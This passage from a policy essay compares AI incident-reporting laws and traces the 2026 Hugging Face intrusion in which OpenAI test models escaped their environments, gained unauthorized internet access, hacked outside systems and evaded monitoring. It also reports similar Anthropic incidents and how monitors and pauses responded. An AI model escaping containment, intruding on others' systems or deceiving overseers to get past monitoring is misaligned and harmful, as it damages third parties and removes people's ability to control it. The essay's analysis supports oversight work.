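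OpenAI may have read the threshold differently on different occasions. It filed a report on the wiki, but the Commission confirmed that it filed none on an incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. It has also been adding other ways to learn about incidents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on another company's model. That channel could be valuable, because such companies often see failures that the model's developer doesn't.

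The AI Office has also begun asking what companies did after their incidents. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response.

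That last question is almost exactly the one this field needs answered, and the Commission can penalize companies for misleading replies. Their answers could show whether incidents led to changes, but not whether a duty to report them made any difference. The Commission probably asked the first question, about how many incidents there were, because it didn't think the reports it had received gave the full number.

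So far the Commission has announced no order or fine in these cases. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, since the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

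### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of the most capable models. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
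3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The first three require that someone was harmed. The fourth doesn't, which makes it one of the few legal duties anywhere to report an AI near miss. Its threshold is still very high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet it.

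The European and Californian laws would cover quite different events. On a plain reading:

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring model unlawfully discriminates against applicants | Reportable once the high-risk rules apply | Not reportable |
| A coding agent empties a customer's live database | Reportable only if the loss counts as serious harm to property | Not reportable unless the damage is catastrophic |
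| A model disables its developer's monitoring by deception, but nobody suffers harm | Unclear | Reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

Both laws would therefore exclude most of the deletions by coding agents, which are among the most useful entries in AIID for an engineer. SB 53 would also exclude many of the other harms in the trackers, including most deepfake fraud and most deaths linked to chatbots.

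A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's reporting system to collect only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

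That last item is an advantage over the EU's rules because it makes clear that a model can cause a reportable incident before release. But the list doesn't include the cause or the remedy, whereas Dixon and Frase's proposed form would collect technical data and context. SB 53 lets developers amend a report if they learn more after filing, but doesn't require them to. Developers often need more than 15 days to find a cause, so the state could end up with a collection of first impressions, much like AIM's early news summaries.

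Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers. The office must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

Very little of the information in incident reports will reach other companies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

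An annual summary is slow for this purpose. An incident in February 2027 would first appear in the report due in January 2028, about eleven months later, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

The reporting section also gives the office no power to order a fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but the text of the reporting section supports its criticism. A developer that decides an event falls below the threshold sends nothing, and the office might never learn of the event.

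Supporters can reasonably reply that it doesn't matter much if a rival developer learns nothing from a report, as long as officials do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later.

On November 18, 2026, six weeks before the first annual report was due, California published recommendations for a much stronger law. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on other organizations' platforms.

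Incidents appear to have influenced a government's proposals. It is hard to credit any tracker for this, because the best-known incidents made headlines around the world. Confidential reports to the state may also have helped, but nobody outside government can tell.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that combine published safety frameworks with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues describe both as inspired by SB 53. New York uses California's definition, which should make the two states' figures easier to compare, but New York will also miss the same events as California.

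AEI says the three laws are built around transparency, which it argues suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Such laws mostly hold developers to safety commitments that the developers wrote themselves. That can be useful, but it is different from a regulator ordering a product out of service, as the FAA did when it grounded Boeing aircraft.

A federal law could leave California without its own supply of incident reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own, and reports under that rule wouldn't have to go to California. One national system would, however, be simpler for companies and could reveal patterns that don't show up in one state's reports.

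H.R. 9333, which members of the House introduced in June 2026, would take a first step toward federal reporting. McGregor says it would define a wide range of terms, including "vulnerability", "hazard" and "adverse event", and set out a path to a national system that begins with voluntary steps. The definitions could affect how quickly reporting is adopted. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have argued that security specialists and people who work on other kinds of safety need different things from a report, and that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption.

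As McGregor describes it, the bill would not let anyone order changes to an AI product, and whether developers could read each other's reports would depend on how the government built the system. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone would have to introduce it again.

### Who can read the reports and who can order a fix

The European and Californian duties differ on the two points that matter most for changing developers' behavior:

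| Duty | Who receives the report | What other developers can read | Can the recipient order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | Article 73 provides for no public register | Yes, once the rules apply |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Only what the company or the Commission chooses to reveal | Yes, through the Commission's powers |
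| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized annual summary | No, though the state's advisers want an emergency shutdown power |

No government appears to have published how many reports it has received under these laws. In Europe, at least two cases are public: OpenAI's filing on the wiki and its disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. California's first figures should come in the January report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, showed nothing filed when it was last available in August 2026.

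That first figure could easily be zero, and a zero would be hard to interpret. There may have been no serious enough incident in 2026, or developers may have missed one or read the definition narrowly. The office could help by also publishing how many reports it received from developers and from the public, and how many of each it judged to fall below the threshold. This would reveal no trade secrets. If the office received 30 reports and found that 29 fell below the threshold, legislators would have good reason to reconsider it.

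### Confidential reports or public ones

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies will write more honest reports if journalists and competitors can't read them. Publishing a detailed account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring might also help someone defeat the same monitoring elsewhere. And a report written within 15 days will often be wrong about the cause, so publishing it immediately could lead other developers to work on the wrong problem.

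SB 53's confidentiality exemption does less for candor than it might seem to, because it covers only requests to the state for its records. On its face, it doesn't stop someone who sues a developer from demanding the developer's own copy in discovery. The exemption would thus protect companies more from embarrassment than from lawsuits, and McGregor thinks lawsuits are what discourage them from writing things down.

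Publishing a report lets other developers test their own products for the same fault, and lets outsiders check whether the report is complete. Outside checks are important here because outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the posts on the German wiki. Publication can also put pressure on companies, as it did on American mine owners once their safety records appeared in financial reports.

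Confidentiality is easier to defend when the recipient acts on the reports. NHTSA can order a recall, and NASA turns pilots' reports into alerts and anonymous public records. California's law requires neither alerts nor individual public records, and the office that receives the reports can't order a fix. A developer could report an incident there, leave the fault unfixed, and face no consequence unless another part of government intervened. Confidentiality is easier to justify in Europe because the AI Office has enforcement powers, though it has yet to show how it will use them.

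AI incident records would be hard to make anonymous the way NASA does with pilots' reports. NASA receives so many reports that it is hard to tell which pilot made a given mistake. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their worst incidents tend to become news. Readers could easily trace an anonymous entry about agents taking over a German wiki to OpenAI.

A better compromise would be to publish less detail, publish it later, and accept that readers will sometimes guess the company. The developer would file a full confidential report, as it does now. Within 90 days, or as soon as a fix was in place, the regulator would publish a page describing what the system did, which safeguard failed, and what the developer changed or why it changed nothing. The page would leave out users' data and any instructions that would help an attacker.

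For the wiki case, such a page might explain how the agents could keep posting on an outside site for two months, which monitor should have caught them, and what OpenAI now checks. Another developer could read it in a few minutes and then search its own logs for agents that repeatedly post to sites unrelated to their tasks.

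## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, followed from event to decision

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training afterwards, and California's governor moved to strengthen the state's AI law. The companies involved have published unusually precise dates for what people learned and decided, so this case offers a better chance than most of finding out whether an incident database influenced any of these decisions.

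| Date in 2026 | What developers decided | How the evidence reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI continued testing after staff saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | Its own staff |
| June 27 | On-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue after a security alert | Its own monitoring |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI repaired part of its infrastructure and resumed testing | An outage that the agents caused |
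| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible | Its own detection |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Its own investigation and contact with Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic reported three similar incidents | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own logs |
| August 7 | OpenAI paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model | Its own tests of Astra |
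| August 18 | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest run | Its investigation and its tests of Astra |
| By September 1 | Anthropic announced that it had temporarily paused some training and testing | Its own review |
| September 25 | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Mostly its own reviews |
| October 23 | OpenAI resumed training | Its own security work |

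### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of a problem about six weeks before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May. They fixed the security problems they could see and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff who handled the June alert traced it to agents communicating without permission, but decided the test could continue.

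OpenAI already had the information it needed, so a public database could not have helped by supplying it. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get a worrying observation to someone who could stop a test. Executives may also have had a more general warning. According to the excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), *The New York Times* later reported that two employees had raised an alarm about security with top executives months earlier and that the executives ignored them. The air traffic controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had much the same experience.

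### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it went public on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it discovered the activity on July 19, when its monitoring flagged it as unusual, and that its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI said in an August talk that it had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own models were responsible.

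People familiar with the matter gave Reuters a less flattering account. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports their claim that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face published its blog post. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) similarly reports a claim that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. The dates fit both versions, since OpenAI's alert came three days after the blog post. It is unclear whether the post prompted anyone at OpenAI to investigate, and no public evidence shows that the FBI told the company anything.

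Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It detected the attack, contained it and published an account within days, which few people harmed by AI could do.

### What the databases recorded

The OECD's AIM had an entry on the day of OpenAI's disclosure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). AIID's editors created theirs a day later, on July 22, according to the notes on the Japanese version of the page (AI Incident Database, *インシデント 1604*, 2026). That is fast for AIID. Atherton explains that the lag between an event and its entry there can vary considerably.

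Both entries were still too late to influence OpenAI's decision to go public, since that decision was what they recorded.

AIM then treated later coverage as new events. It added OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) on July 25. The next day it added OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which dates the break-in to July 22, more than a week too late. A month later it added OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), whose summary misdescribes the event as a trial of a new feature for OpenAI's coding product. Anyone counting entries would find four intrusions. AIM also classified OpenAI's pause as an incident, in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*.

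AIID sensibly kept everything in one entry, which linked to 12 reports by late November. But the list leaves out the documents an engineer would learn most from. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. The entry doesn't link to either document or to OpenAI's announcement of the pause, and its summary and editor's notes don't mention what OpenAI changed.

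### Anthropic checks its own records

Anthropic had no part in the intrusion, so its response is the closest this case comes to what incident databases are meant to achieve. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents in which its models had got into other organizations' systems, the earliest in April.

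Anthropic had held the evidence for months but found it only after learning from a competitor's failure what to look for. This supports McGregor's view that developers repeat failures partly because they don't know about them, although the warnings OpenAI ignored count against that view.

Anthropic also needed surprisingly little information to start its search. It was enough to know that models under test had reached the internet without permission, and Anthropic announced its results nearly four weeks before OpenAI's technical report came out. The details still mattered, and three days after OpenAI's disclosure, prominent people in AI were demanding more of them. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who runs a research center at Georgetown University, as wanting them "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

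AIID's short summary contained that fact, so a developer who had missed the news could have read the entry on July 22 and begun the same review. But there is no reason to credit AIID with Anthropic's review, because Anthropic credited OpenAI's incident, there is no sign that it used a database, and it would certainly have heard the news anyway.

This reflects the limits of the case as much as those of the databases, because the intrusion made headlines around the world and a tracker had almost nothing to add. The case can show that a developer will sometimes act within days on another company's failure, but not what would happen after an incident that only a local newspaper had covered, where a tracker might make a difference. It is also weak evidence about harms such as biased lending, because after the intrusion every leading developer could see that its own tests might go wrong in the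 same way and that the next victim might sue.

Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at Google.

Anthropic then temporarily paused high-risk tests and some reinforcement learning, added tools to stop models that try to leave a test environment, and set stricter requirements for outside testers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). The evidence for these changes came from Anthropic's own logs, but the company might not have looked at them without OpenAI's disclosure.

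### Why OpenAI paused training

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause announced in August as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had a second reason to act besides the intrusion. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

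OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both causes, along with rapid progress in its research. It gives enough detail to separate some of the measures:

| What OpenAI did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, immediately after the incident | The intrusion |
| Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra |
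| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Both |
| Held its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| Required monitoring of all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The intrusion |
| Required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Astra |

The first measure came before the Astra assessment, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to the intrusion. The monitoring rule for Sol-level models suggests the same, because OpenAI had rated Sol below the critical level, and Astra's rating alone gave it little reason to watch weaker models more closely.

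The two-week pause is harder to attribute. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, before the Astra assessment, but that may have been the immediate stop to research runs. OpenAI hasn't said when the two weeks began, which would help settle the matter. Its August 26 account lists delays to major training runs among its responses to the incident, but a week earlier it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

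The two causes may also overlap. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reported that a model from the same family gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. That must have made the Astra results more worrying.

OpenAI would probably have paused some work on Astra even without the intrusion, because its policy required it. The intrusion probably made the pause broader and led OpenAI to monitor other models. Public pressure may also have contributed, since safety experts had signed a letter calling for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development. None of OpenAI's explanations mentions an incident database, and it had little need for one because it had its own logs and test results.

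### Whether the new rules worked

OpenAI's new procedures address the failures of May and June by setting out when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That is a great improvement on eight days, but it is still a long time when a model can carry out an attack in hours.

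OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Most responses to AI incidents lack this kind of check. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so a test on the same incident may overstate how well the monitors work. According to Kahn, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the outside analysis, found that AI models reviewing the logs often missed key details or were wrong.

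The events of September were a better test, with mixed results. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different reason for the pause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month. Both could have contributed. The September lapse came after OpenAI had begun isolating its research systems more strictly, so those changes had not fully solved the problem.

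OpenAI resumed training four weeks later. This time it barred all internet access when training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI expects to have to pause again. It could help outsiders judge the new rules by publishing how many serious alerts staff received each month, how many led to a halt, and how long each halt took.

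### How California responded

| Date in 2026 | Decision | How the evidence reached the people deciding |
|---|---|---|
| August 21 | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 | OpenAI's own experience |
| Week of August 24 | Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | Probably public disclosures and the press |
| By September 9 | California said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold | Not public |
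| By September 18 | Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans | Public alarm over several incidents |
| By November 16 | California's attorney general sued OpenAI | Not public, though OpenAI had published a great deal |
| November 18 | California published proposals for a stronger law | An expert group and state agencies |

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI now wants the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while they train and test their models, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. The request may be sincere, but OpenAI had just begun doing something very similar itself, so such a law would add little to its costs and considerably more to those of competitors without similar systems.

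CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Pho that the veto had been a mistake. The governor could already see from the vetoed bill what a stronger law might contain, without an incident report. As with the helicopter route in Washington, a serious incident made the person in charge more willing to act on an existing proposal.

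The order convened a group of experts to consider how the state could ensure that someone shuts down a dangerous model in time. According to the Governor of California, the November proposals would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training. Expanded reporting would address the gap that the intrusion exposed, but the legislature would still have to pass it.

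All of these decisions came after the AIM and AIID entries, so a database could have influenced them. The November proposals are the most likely case. The governor's announcement gives no source for its count of "dozens" of recent incidents, and a tracker is one possible source. If the agencies used one, it might have helped show that the intrusion was part of a pattern. But newspapers were also publishing lists of incidents by then, so officials could probably have seen the pattern without a tracker.

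The attorneys general can get evidence that outside researchers could not. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days at its offices and limited them to the events of July 7 to 13. They had no access to the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. Kahn argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. The attorneys general have some of that power through subpoenas, but they use it for legal cases and have no duty to tell other developers what to fix.

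California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the intrusion, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). By then OpenAI had published a long account of the warnings it had missed, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. If OpenAI publishes less about its next serious incident, this legal pressure may be one reason.
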